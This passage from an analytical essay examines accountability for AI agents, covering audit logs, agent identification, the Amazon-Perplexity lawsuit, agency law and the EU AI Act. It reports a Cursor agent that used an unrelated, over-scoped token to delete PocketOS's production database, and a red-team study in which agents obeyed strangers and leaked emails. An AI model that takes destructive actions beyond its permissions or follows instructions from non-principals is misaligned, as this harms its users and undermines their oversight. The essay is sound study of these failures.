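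The main log can also leave out private text. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing a keyed hash in place of details that an auditor only has to match. The harness could record that a reply contained the same address as the pickup location without showing the address, and someone without the key couldn't work out the address by trying every one in Toronto. The full text could stay in an encrypted store that opens only for an investigation. Leathern recommends giving agents narrow, temporary access, processing more data on the user's device, and letting users see the audit record.

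Keeping records for audits still conflicts with protecting privacy. Data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR encourage companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but nobody knows in advance which field a dispute will depend on. If a company deletes old approval prompts to protect its users' privacy, it may become impossible to tell whether a user agreed to something. Long-term memory makes this harder, because Shah and Kathrotia's design keeps the conversation a stored note came from for as long as the note exists. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown which privacy methods would leave enough evidence for an audit.

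The time and storage needed for records are a weaker objection, at least for text. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of transfer, and records averaged 524 bytes. A run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records, so a company with a million such runs a day would store about half a terabyte a day. The full conversations take up extra space.

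Auditing agents that work by looking at a screen requires much more storage. A thousand screenshots take up between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes, and the harness can't fetch them again later because the page may have changed. Some checks also require a model call, for example to decide whether a summary has kept an instruction in different words. Nobody has measured what such a check would cost in real use or how many lost instructions it would catch.

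The records of one long run can fill half a megabyte, about as many characters as a novel. Nobody would want to read them from beginning to end, but an auditor can search them. If the harness stores approvals, recipients and types of data in separate fields, the auditor can search for every message that contained a home address and had no approval for sharing it. A text search for "address" would miss a message that gives only a street and a number. In tests of Agent Flight Recorder, structured searches were more precise than text searches of ordinary logs at finding blocked actions and delegated tasks.

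## Can outsiders tell that an agent acted, and for whom?

Meta could look up what Muse had done for Matt Robb, but Usman, the buyer, had only the messages. They came from Robb's Marketplace account, so Usman thought Robb was writing them. Banks, shops and employers can have the same problem even though they keep their own logs, because those logs record which account was used, and an agent often uses a person's account.

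### Borrowed credentials

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how this happens in an agentic browser, a web browser with an agent built in. When a customer signs in to a shop, the shop gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to identify the customer. The agent's requests include the same cookie. Because they also come from the customer's own computer, the shop records that the customer placed the order.

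An agent can also use a delegated access token, the kind of digital key that OAuth provides, or have its own identity.

| How the agent gets in | What the service can see | What someone can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The user's password or signed-in browser | The user's account, with nothing to separate the agent's actions from the user's | The user's whole login, which also shuts the user out until they sign in again |
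| A delegated access token | The user's account, the app that holds the token, and the permissions the app received | That app's token, while the user's own login keeps working |
| A separate identity | The agent's own account and, if the service recorded the link, the person it works for | The agent's account or one of its permissions |

Suppose a bank customer finds a $400 transfer that she doesn't recognise. If her agent used her password, the bank sees an ordinary login, and she has to change the password to keep the agent out. If the agent used a token issued to a budgeting app, the bank can see that the transfer came through the app, and either she or the bank can cancel the app's access. But if she also uses the app herself, the token doesn't show whether she or the agent made the transfer.

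An employer that gives an agent its own account can see when the agent opens a payroll file, and can suspend that account without locking out any staff. The employer still has to record which employee the agent was working for at the time.

Tokens and separate accounts work only on services that support them, while a borrowed login works on almost any website the user can visit. Amazon, for example, has a software interface for its affiliate programme, but Educated Guesswork notes that the terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app. Customers who want an outside agent to buy something there may have to let it use their login.

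### What agents reveal about themselves

People may not know they are dealing with an agent, since 21 of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues are not documented as disclosing this by default. The business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, such as a company that builds a support agent on one of them.

Websites can look for technical signs that an agent made a request. Browsers normally send a user-agent string, text that names the software making the request, and every request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection. Seven of the 30 products publish stable strings and address ranges that a website can check. Six use strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their requests resemble ordinary browsing. One product, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signs its requests.

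For 16 products, the researchers found no clear statement about how the agent behaves on the web, such as whether it obeys robots.txt, a file where a website sets rules for automated visitors. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Many websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers often copy a popular browser's user-agent string, and a string that resembles Chrome's isn't necessarily meant to deceive. Educated Guesswork points out that the ordinary browsers Vivaldi and Brave use Chrome's string much of the time, and that Chrome's own string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason. The string was a poor form of identification long before agents existed, because any program can send any string.

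### How a website checks a signed request

A digital signature is much harder to copy. ChatGPT Agent uses a general web standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one.
2. When the agent requests a page, OpenAI's software takes certain parts of the request, such as the website's name and the time, and uses the private key to compute a signature from them.
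3. The software sends the request with the signature, a note of which parts it covers, and a label for the key.
4. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature against those parts. The check fails if someone has changed any of them or signed with a different key.

The website can also reject signatures more than a few minutes old, which makes it harder to copy a signed request and resend it later.

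If the check succeeds, the website's operator can tell that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which user the agent is working for or whether that user wanted this particular purchase. The operator can tell even less from an unsigned request, because it could come from a person or from any agent that doesn't sign its requests.

Signing is also easier for an agent that runs on its provider's computers, as ChatGPT Agent does. If a provider put one private key into a browser that millions of people download, someone would probably extract it and use it to sign other requests. The provider could avoid this by signing each request on its own servers, but it would then learn more about which sites its users visit.

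### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of this follows a plan made before most of these products had agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assessed three kinds of measures for finding out who uses agents, and where, why and how.

Three measures can make an agent's actions more visible. An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction and which agent it is. It extends the idea of a watermark, which marks text, images or audio, to actions such as booking a flight. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens. An activity log is useful for finding harms that appear slowly. If many companies use the same agent to hire staff, for instance, a bias may become visible only when someone compares a large number of its decisions.

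The measures work better together because the organisations involved see different things. An airline sees only the requests that reach it, while the deployer can in principle see everything the agent does. If a suspicious booking carried an identifier, the airline would know whom to ask, and the deployer could then use its log to find which part of the system was at fault. Chan and colleagues wanted more research before anyone introduced the measures, partly because such systems could put privacy at risk and give power to a few companies.

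Progress since then has been slow. OpenAI's signatures are a partial version of the first measure, but at the end of 2025 no other product in the index had them. More products support shared standards for connecting to other software than for identifying themselves. Twenty of the 30 support MCP, and six, all business platforms, support Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents work together.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the initiative names agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities for new standards. These priorities are a useful start, but they don't yet give a bank anything to check.

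Website operators may also need to know more than whose agent is visiting. *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (2026) compares agents with web browsers, whose makers have spent years negotiating with website operators through public standards bodies. Operators know roughly what a browser will do with a page, but an agent might read the page once and forget it, or store and republish it. A signature would identify whose agent it was, but not what it would do with the page.

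### Agents that obey the wrong person

An identifier can also point to the wrong person if the agent has confused its owner with someone else. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, agents disclosed 124 emails to someone other than their owner. Twenty AI researchers, most of them trying to make the agents fail, tested six agents running on OpenClaw for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also write to it by email or on the chat service Discord.

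The agents had their own email accounts, which gave them a form of separate identity. Some still followed instructions from people who weren't their owners. In another case, Shapira and colleagues found that someone could pose as an agent's owner. Other outcomes included destructive commands and the partial takeover of a system. The agents did resist some attempts, including a request to help forge emails.

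The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were encouraged to break the agents, which had few restrictions on the commands they could run. A commercial agent with tighter permissions might do better.

Even so, the results show that identifying an agent may not reveal who instructed it. If a stranger persuades an agent to email a confidential file, the email will come from the agent's real address, and any signature on it will be valid. The recipient could trace the email to the agent and perhaps to its owner, who may have known nothing about it. To find the stranger, an investigator would need a record of who gave the agent the instruction, and some proof of that person's identity beyond the name they used on Discord.

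### Amazon and Perplexity

The biggest legal dispute over an undeclared agent began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through a customer's account.

Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its website. Amazon complained that Comet "covertly poses as a human customer" by identifying itself as Chrome. It argued that to protect its customers, it needs to know when an agent is present, because criminals could plant instructions that hijack the agent. It also objected that Comet interferes with the personalised shopping experience Amazon has built.

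Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also told the court Amazon wanted to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising.

Planted instructions are a real danger, and a shop that can't recognise agents will find it harder to investigate a strange order. But Educated Guesswork, whose author used to work for the browser maker Mozilla and openly sides with users, doubts that this danger alone explains the lawsuit, because criminals have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, because an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

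A district court barred the Assistant from Amazon in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order a week later and overturned it on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

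They relied on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The requests to Amazon come from the user's computer. Amazon had argued that the user can't be the only one accessing its site, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is lost.

Educated Guesswork finds this argument weak, because Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer and the shopping would continue without the connection. But it also points out that the company behind an agentic browser could send it commands unrelated to what the user asked for, so a request from someone's computer doesn't prove that the person wanted it.

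The ruling treats the user as the one who acted. Amazon's own records would show the same thing when an agent uses the user's login. The ruling doesn't settle whether agents should have to identify themselves. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its decision to the facts of the case and set no general principle for agents. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

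Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 18 August, according to FindLaw, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so it did not decide the case.

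### Who benefits from identification?

Amazon had also begun to block Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of its visits. Muse may have been easier to recognise than Comet because it runs on Meta's cloud computers, not the customer's own.

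An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The first demand would let Amazon see that an agent is placing an order, which would help it investigate fraud. The second would let Amazon turn the agent away, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

When a shop makes both demands, agents that identify themselves honestly are at the greatest disadvantage. ChatGPT Agent's signature makes it the easiest product in the index to recognise and therefore to block. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from OpenAI and Google too. Companies have a good reason not to sign their agents if signed agents lose access while disguised ones get in.

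Educated Guesswork warns that the same argument could extend to other software. A website's owner could ban ad blockers in the site's terms and then sue the maker of a browser with one built in. Some owners might also prefer that visitors didn't use screen readers. If owners could demand proof of which program a visitor is using, they could refuse any program they disliked.

Identifying agents can also make it harder for their users to stay anonymous. A shop already knows its signed-in customers, so telling it that an agent is placing the order reveals little more about them. But someone who sends an agent to read about an illness or contact a support group may not have told those websites who they are. If the agent used the same permanent identifier everywhere, the websites could combine their records and learn a lot about that person.

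As a compromise, an agent could show which company runs it and use a different random identifier on each website. Only the company could connect an identifier to a user, for example after a court order. This would hide users' identities from the websites, but the company would hold a record of where millions of people had sent their agents. Chan and colleagues' concerns about privacy and concentrated power apply strongly to such a record.

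It is also unclear how this would work for people who run agents themselves, as many OpenClaw users do. They could create their own keys, but websites would have little reason to trust an unfamiliar key. If websites accepted signatures only from a few large companies, these people would have to use those companies' agents or disguise their own. Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses that rent out computing power could help oversee agents run without a central deployer, but that wouldn't cover agents running on home computers.

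The case for agents identifying themselves is therefore strongest in places that already know the user and where mistakes are expensive, such as banks, company systems and shop checkouts. Even there, a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if a second rule limited when a dominant platform could refuse them. Amazon itself could benefit from such a limit, since it is testing an agent called "Buy for Me" that, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, buys from other retailers on its customers' behalf.

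## Does an agent's opacity excuse the people who deploy it?

Tracing an agent's action to a person doesn't settle whether that person should answer for it. If an agent wipes a client's files overnight, its deployer may say, "I didn't know it would do that, and I couldn't have stopped it." People normally accept this excuse when it is true. Few would blame a driver whose well-maintained brakes failed without warning.

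### The responsibility gap

The argument that opacity excuses people goes back to 2004, when Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible for machines that learn. Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. This view is easy to apply to ordinary products. People know how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down their own house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

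Machines that learn are harder to fit into this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The building's operator never told the lift to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Engineers can't look up the reason either, because its neural network stores what it has learned as numbers instead of a list of rules.

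Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias considers this unrealistic.

The argument fits today's agents fairly well, because an agent's behaviour depends on the files, emails and web pages it reads as it works, and nobody can list those in advance. Unlike the lift, an agent doesn't usually retrain itself, since a language model's internal numbers usually stay the same while people use it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the gap to AI agents, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control, so an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

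Responsibility doesn't require complete control, however. A deployer who can't predict which file an agent will wrongly delete can still expect some wrong deletions and keep backups. Matthias rejects this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out errors. But people often have to take precautions without guarantees. A cook who can't tell which chickens carry salmonella is still responsible for cooking all of them properly.

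Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Matthias sets this aside as "a different point", though it is the main point in many disputes about agents. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Answering for the choice to deploy

The main reply to Matthias is that deploying a system one can't inspect is itself a choice. The deployer may have no control over a tool call late in an agent's run, but decides whether to run the agent, what it can access, and whether anyone can repair its mistakes. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides responsibility among the model, the agent software and the tools, but assigns the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. On this view,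 opacity is a reason to be more careful, so a deployer who knew about it has less of an excuse.

Matthias answers that society can't do without these machines. One example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If the alternative is no diagnosis, using an opaque system may be the right choice even though it sometimes makes mistakes. Few agents are this necessary, and a company that wants help with programming can use an agent without giving it access to the passwords for its live systems.

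The reply goes too far if it means that people who deploy an agent accept everything that follows. People can only weigh dangers they know about or could reasonably discover. If a provider promises that an agent will never send an email without approval, and the agent sends one anyway, the user decided to use it based on false information. Some users hardly choose, such as employees whose company has an agent switched on by default.

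Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" for two things. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) distinguishes being to blame for harm from having to answer for it. Suppose a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care. Kiener argues that the same is true of anyone who causes a kind of harm they were already obliged to guard against.

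The deployer of an opaque agent can still answer for choosing it and for the precautions around it, even if nobody can explain why the model did what it did. The deployer's account can be short and doesn't require a technical explanation.

Kiener also argues that adding more people doesn't reduce what each has to answer for. Suppose Carol's software makes a self-driving car speed up when fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted the car with tyres that grip less on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would cause a crash alone, but together they do, so both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, not a gap in responsibility.

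This doesn't completely refute Matthias, because people who took proper care can answer for the harm and still avoid blame. In some cases, everyone may give a good account, leaving the victim with nobody to blame. But an agent's opacity alone doesn't prove that a case is like that. Someone first has to ask the deployer what they knew and what they did about it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, from the company of the same name, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder gave his account in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, replied in a blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke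 your database. Guardrails fix that*).

The agent was working in the staging environment, which is for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production data was gone.

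The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, got involved. Newer backups had existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable.

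The table lists what each party decided, what it could have known, and how it might have prevented the loss. The entries for Cursor and Anthropic are less certain because they rest on Crane's account and on how such products generally work. ABC News asked both companies for comment but did not report a reply.

| Party | What it decided | What it knew or could have known | What it could have done |
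|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user and deployer | To run the agent where it could find the token, and to rely on Railway's backups | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says he didn't know the token could delete volumes. | Kept the token away from the agent and a recent copy of the data elsewhere |
| Cursor, the agent company | How the harness controls commands, and which safety features to advertise | Its limits had failed before. Crane cites a "critical bug" that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025. | Held any request to delete cloud storage until a person approved it |
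| Anthropic, the model company | To offer the model for programming agents | Models sometimes exceed their instructions, but Anthropic had no way to know about this token in advance. | Trained the model to ask before using credentials it comes across, though without any guarantee |
| Railway, the cloud host | To carry out deletions requested by software at once, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them | Agents were using its service, and it was promoting a connection for them. | Applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion |

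PocketOS lost its data because the model guessed, the model could reach the token, the token had too much power, and Railway carried out the deletion immediately. If any one of these had been otherwise, PocketOS would have kept its data or recovered it quickly. By Kiener's standard, all four parties have something to answer for.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a suitable token was available. Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, so Crane exaggerates in writing that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab writes that the right kind of token existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab isn't quite right either, because even a project token can do anything within its environment, as The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, points out. A token for changing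 domains in production could therefore still have deleted the production data.

Crane's post also doesn't establish which safeguards were active at Cursor, including whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command or whether PocketOS had turned approval off. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. The quoted rule doesn't mention cloud storage, but Crane is right that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", so something outside the model has to block the action.

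Nobody has explained exactly why the model guessed. That matters for judging Anthropic and perhaps Cursor, but hardly at all for judging PocketOS and Railway, which decided where to keep a token and how quickly to delete data. Crane's best excuse is that he didn't know how much the token could do, which Railway could have displayed when he created it. His reliance on backups stored with the original data is harder to excuse, because a person or a faulty script could also have deleted the volume.

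Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, because its dashboard already delayed deletions. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the older behaviour, where a valid request simply runs. That design was reasonable when people wrote those scripts for known tasks, but much less so once Railway was inviting agents to manage its customers' projects. Within about a week, Railway (2026) announced that deletions requested by software could also be undone for 48 hours, so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip".

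### Many hands

In the days after the deletion, almost everyone involved blamed someone else. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many people online blamed Crane. Leib's report for ABC News described Cursor as Railway's product, so some readers will have blamed the wrong company.

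This is an example of the problem of many hands, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and nobody is held responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on Nissenbaum to warn that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which is about people who ask chatbots for advice, describes how developers, platforms and users can each cite the system's complexity to play down their part.

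The problem of many hands needs a different remedy from a responsibility gap, though the two can look alike to the victim. In a responsibility gap, nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, so it makes sense to share the cost, for example through insurance. Several parties could have prevented the harm at PocketOS. Sharing the cost would help the rental firms, but it would give nobody a reason to fix the tokens. Giving someone that reason takes good records and an agreement, made in advance, about who is responsible for what.

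Kiener's view that responsibility multiplies is a good answer to the excuse that others were involved too. It is less helpful to a rental firm that wants to recover its losses. Four companies may each owe the firm an explanation, but the explanations can contradict each other, and none of them determines how much each company should pay.

### The user who clicked "approve"

Blame can also fall too heavily on one person, usually the one closest to the accident, even if they had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

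Approval prompts could easily shift blame from the company that deployed the agent to the user. Suppose a developer has answered fifty of them in an afternoon, then approves "make clean && make" in a project where it deletes the source code. The company can now point to the words "user approved" in the log. But the company decided how often to ask, what to display and whether the developer could undo the command.

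The developer didn't know what the command would do, so they don't meet Matthias's knowledge condition. Clicking through prompts by habit is also weak evidence of a free choice, which is his other condition. The developer may have to answer for not checking, but most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the prompt that hid the consequence.

Some users deserve the blame. If the first prompt of the day is "Delete the production database? This cannot be undone" and the user approves it without reading it, the company has met its responsibility. A user who turns off all the checks after a clear warning may also be to blame. Matt Robb's case is less clear, because it isn't known what the screen showed when he chose "Allow Always".

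Onlookers often blame the user before they know such details. After Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files from a developer's machine, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Reddit users considered it "a classic case of FAFO", slang for getting what you asked for. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, likewise accuses Crane of trying to shift responsibility for his decisions onto "high-tech code-autocomplete".

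Alvim has a point, because Crane ran the company and had far more control over its tools and backups than someone who only answers prompts. "Moral crumple zone" would fit better if PocketOS had blamed a junior employee who happened to be using Cursor that afternoon.

### Would it be different with a human agent?

If Crane had hired a contractor who found a key in an unrelated drawer and used it to empty the company's storeroom, agency law would cover much of the case. It applies when one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, who keeps the right to control the work. The agent owes the principal loyalty, obedience and care, and must pass on relevant information. The principal bears the consequences of what the agent does with permission.

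The contractor would have failed in the duties of obedience and care. Crane could sue, and the contractor would have savings and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has neither, so this one lost nothing by writing its "confession". After Cursor's customer support bot made up an answer in an earlier case, the AI adviser Cassie Kozyrkov said that AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, "so it falls on you" (Fortune).

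Loyalty is a bigger problem. In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues explain that a human agent can't serve several principals unless all of them consent. An AI agent follows instructions from several companies as well as the user, and when those instructions conflict, the developer's generally override the user's. Anthropic's plan to have Claude Fable 5 silently limit its help with some AI research is an example.

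Cheong and colleagues don't want the software to be completely loyal to the user either, since that would make it an "AI henchman" that carries out illegal orders. They also reject treating the software as an assistant agent under the company that provides it, because software can't be personally liable. They think the only plausible option is to treat the company as the legal agent and make it fully responsible for what its software does.

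This would suit a literary agency that uses AI to pitch a new author's book to publishers, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS much. Cheong and colleagues find no agency relationship when someone uses Cursor to update their own blog, because Cursor acts under the user's name. PocketOS used Cursor in a similar way. Divided loyalty doesn't seem to have caused the deletion either. By Crane's account, his own rules and Cursor's both required the agent to avoid destructive actions.

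In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) find the comparison with human agents more useful, particularly for judging the user. They analyse US legal principles under which someone who delegates work can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. A car rental firm might ask on this basis whether Crane should have let an agent work where it could find that token.

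Gabison and Xian also discuss the case for treating AI failures as product defects, which could make a provider liable even if it had been careful. One reason is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, and users often can't assess or change how an agent works. Providers object that they can't foresee everything users will do with their agents. Gabison and Xian therefore want providers and users to divide the risk by contract, once lawmakers and courts have made clear who is liable by default.

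This is sensible for two large companies, but a small business usually has to accept a provider's standard terms. At PocketOS, Railway could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply, but a rule that considers only the agent's user and maker would overlook it because it was neither.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, doubt that applying agency law directly is the best approach. They use it to identify problems to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look for solutions in software. Many of these solutions involve APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other. For example, a bank's API can refuse a large transfer whether or not the agent is loyal. They also find that current methods of training models to behave well leave out loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both.

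PocketOS is a good test of this approach. Railway's API allowed the deletion because the token was valid, and a small change to the API later made such deletions reversible. Desai and Riedl are probably right that such changes protect users better than holding software to a human agent's duties. But this approach depends on someone making the change in time, and it doesn't settle who should compensate the rental firms if nobody does. Gabison and Xian's questions about care and liability are more useful for deciding that.

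### A named owner for each agent

Companies can reduce the problem of many hands by naming one person responsible for each agent. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports the concerns of ten people who work on AI governance in large companies. Some companies have thousands of agents, many of them built by staff without technical training. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that a company first needs a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said.

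The interviewees worried about agents that keep giving themselves new tasks and have no clear owner who can switch them off. They also worried about inherited access, because an agent often runs with the permissions of the employee who created it. A colleague who isn't allowed to see medical records might get them by asking the agent. Elsayed and Jones propose a card for each agent that lists its owner, its developer, the tools it connects to, how independently it works, and evidence that it has only the access it needs.

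Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in registers and cards. The support for named owners also comes from the ten interviews. The reported results of their survey of 370 executives cover other measures, with 80.2% rating automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical and 76.1% saying the same of clear audit trails.

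In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies of accountability for language models. They write that organisations "routinely lack a named accountable actor", but don't say how many organisations do. They also criticise calls for human oversight that don't specify who reviews what, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule the system.

An employee who is listed on the register as an agent's owner but can't see its log, withdraw its credentials or switch it off is in a moral crumple zone. To be fairly held responsible, the owner needs those powers, enough time to use them, and knowledge of what the agent can reach. At PocketOS, a register might have listed the agent with Crane as its owner and still left out the token, because nobody had meant the agent to have it.

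## What does the law ask of those who deploy agents?

When a company's agent harms someone outside the company, the law determines who is responsible and what evidence they must produce, even if the company has named an owner for the agent. Few legislators had agents in mind when they wrote the rules that now apply. The European Union regulates some uses of AI before harm occurs, while the United States relies mostly on existing law and on lawsuits afterward.

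### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically counts as an AI system, so the general rules cover it. The duties that matter most for override and audit apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as an agent that ranks job applicants.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
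|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 26 | Deployer | The deployer follows the instructions for use, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it, and keeps its logs for at least six months |

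AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that a business that builds an agent and launches it under its own brand may count as the agent's provider, even if it didn't train the model. The model company's compliance work doesn't cover that business.

Article 12 requires a log but mostly doesn't specify what it must contain. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A recruitment agent's log could therefore record that a manager approved a rejection but omit what the manager saw on the screen, and it would be arguable whether that met the requirement.

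The duty to keep logs also has a gap. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the recruitment agent runs on its provider's servers, the employer may hold few of the logs. Article 19 puts a similar duty on the provider, so the logs should exist, but a rejected applicant might have to pursue both companies to get them.

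The "safe state" in Article 14 is a demanding requirement for an agent, because stopping the model isn't enough if a background task keeps emailing rejections. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but it doesn't specify how many bad decisions they have to catch. Article 26 helps the employee who might otherwise take the blame for an agent they couldn't control, because it requires the employer to give overseers the training and authority they need.

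None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason the regulation gives for the delay is that technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, the one on quality management.

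A high-risk agent put on the market before the duties take effect is exempt from most of them unless its design later changes significantly. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long. A provider that replaced the underlying model and rewrote the harness would find it hard to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

### Why many personal agents fall outside these rules

Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Sorting an inbox or buying a coat isn't on the list, although an agent doing these tasks may read medical letters and spend hundreds of dollars. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, rather than by how much access a particular user has granted.

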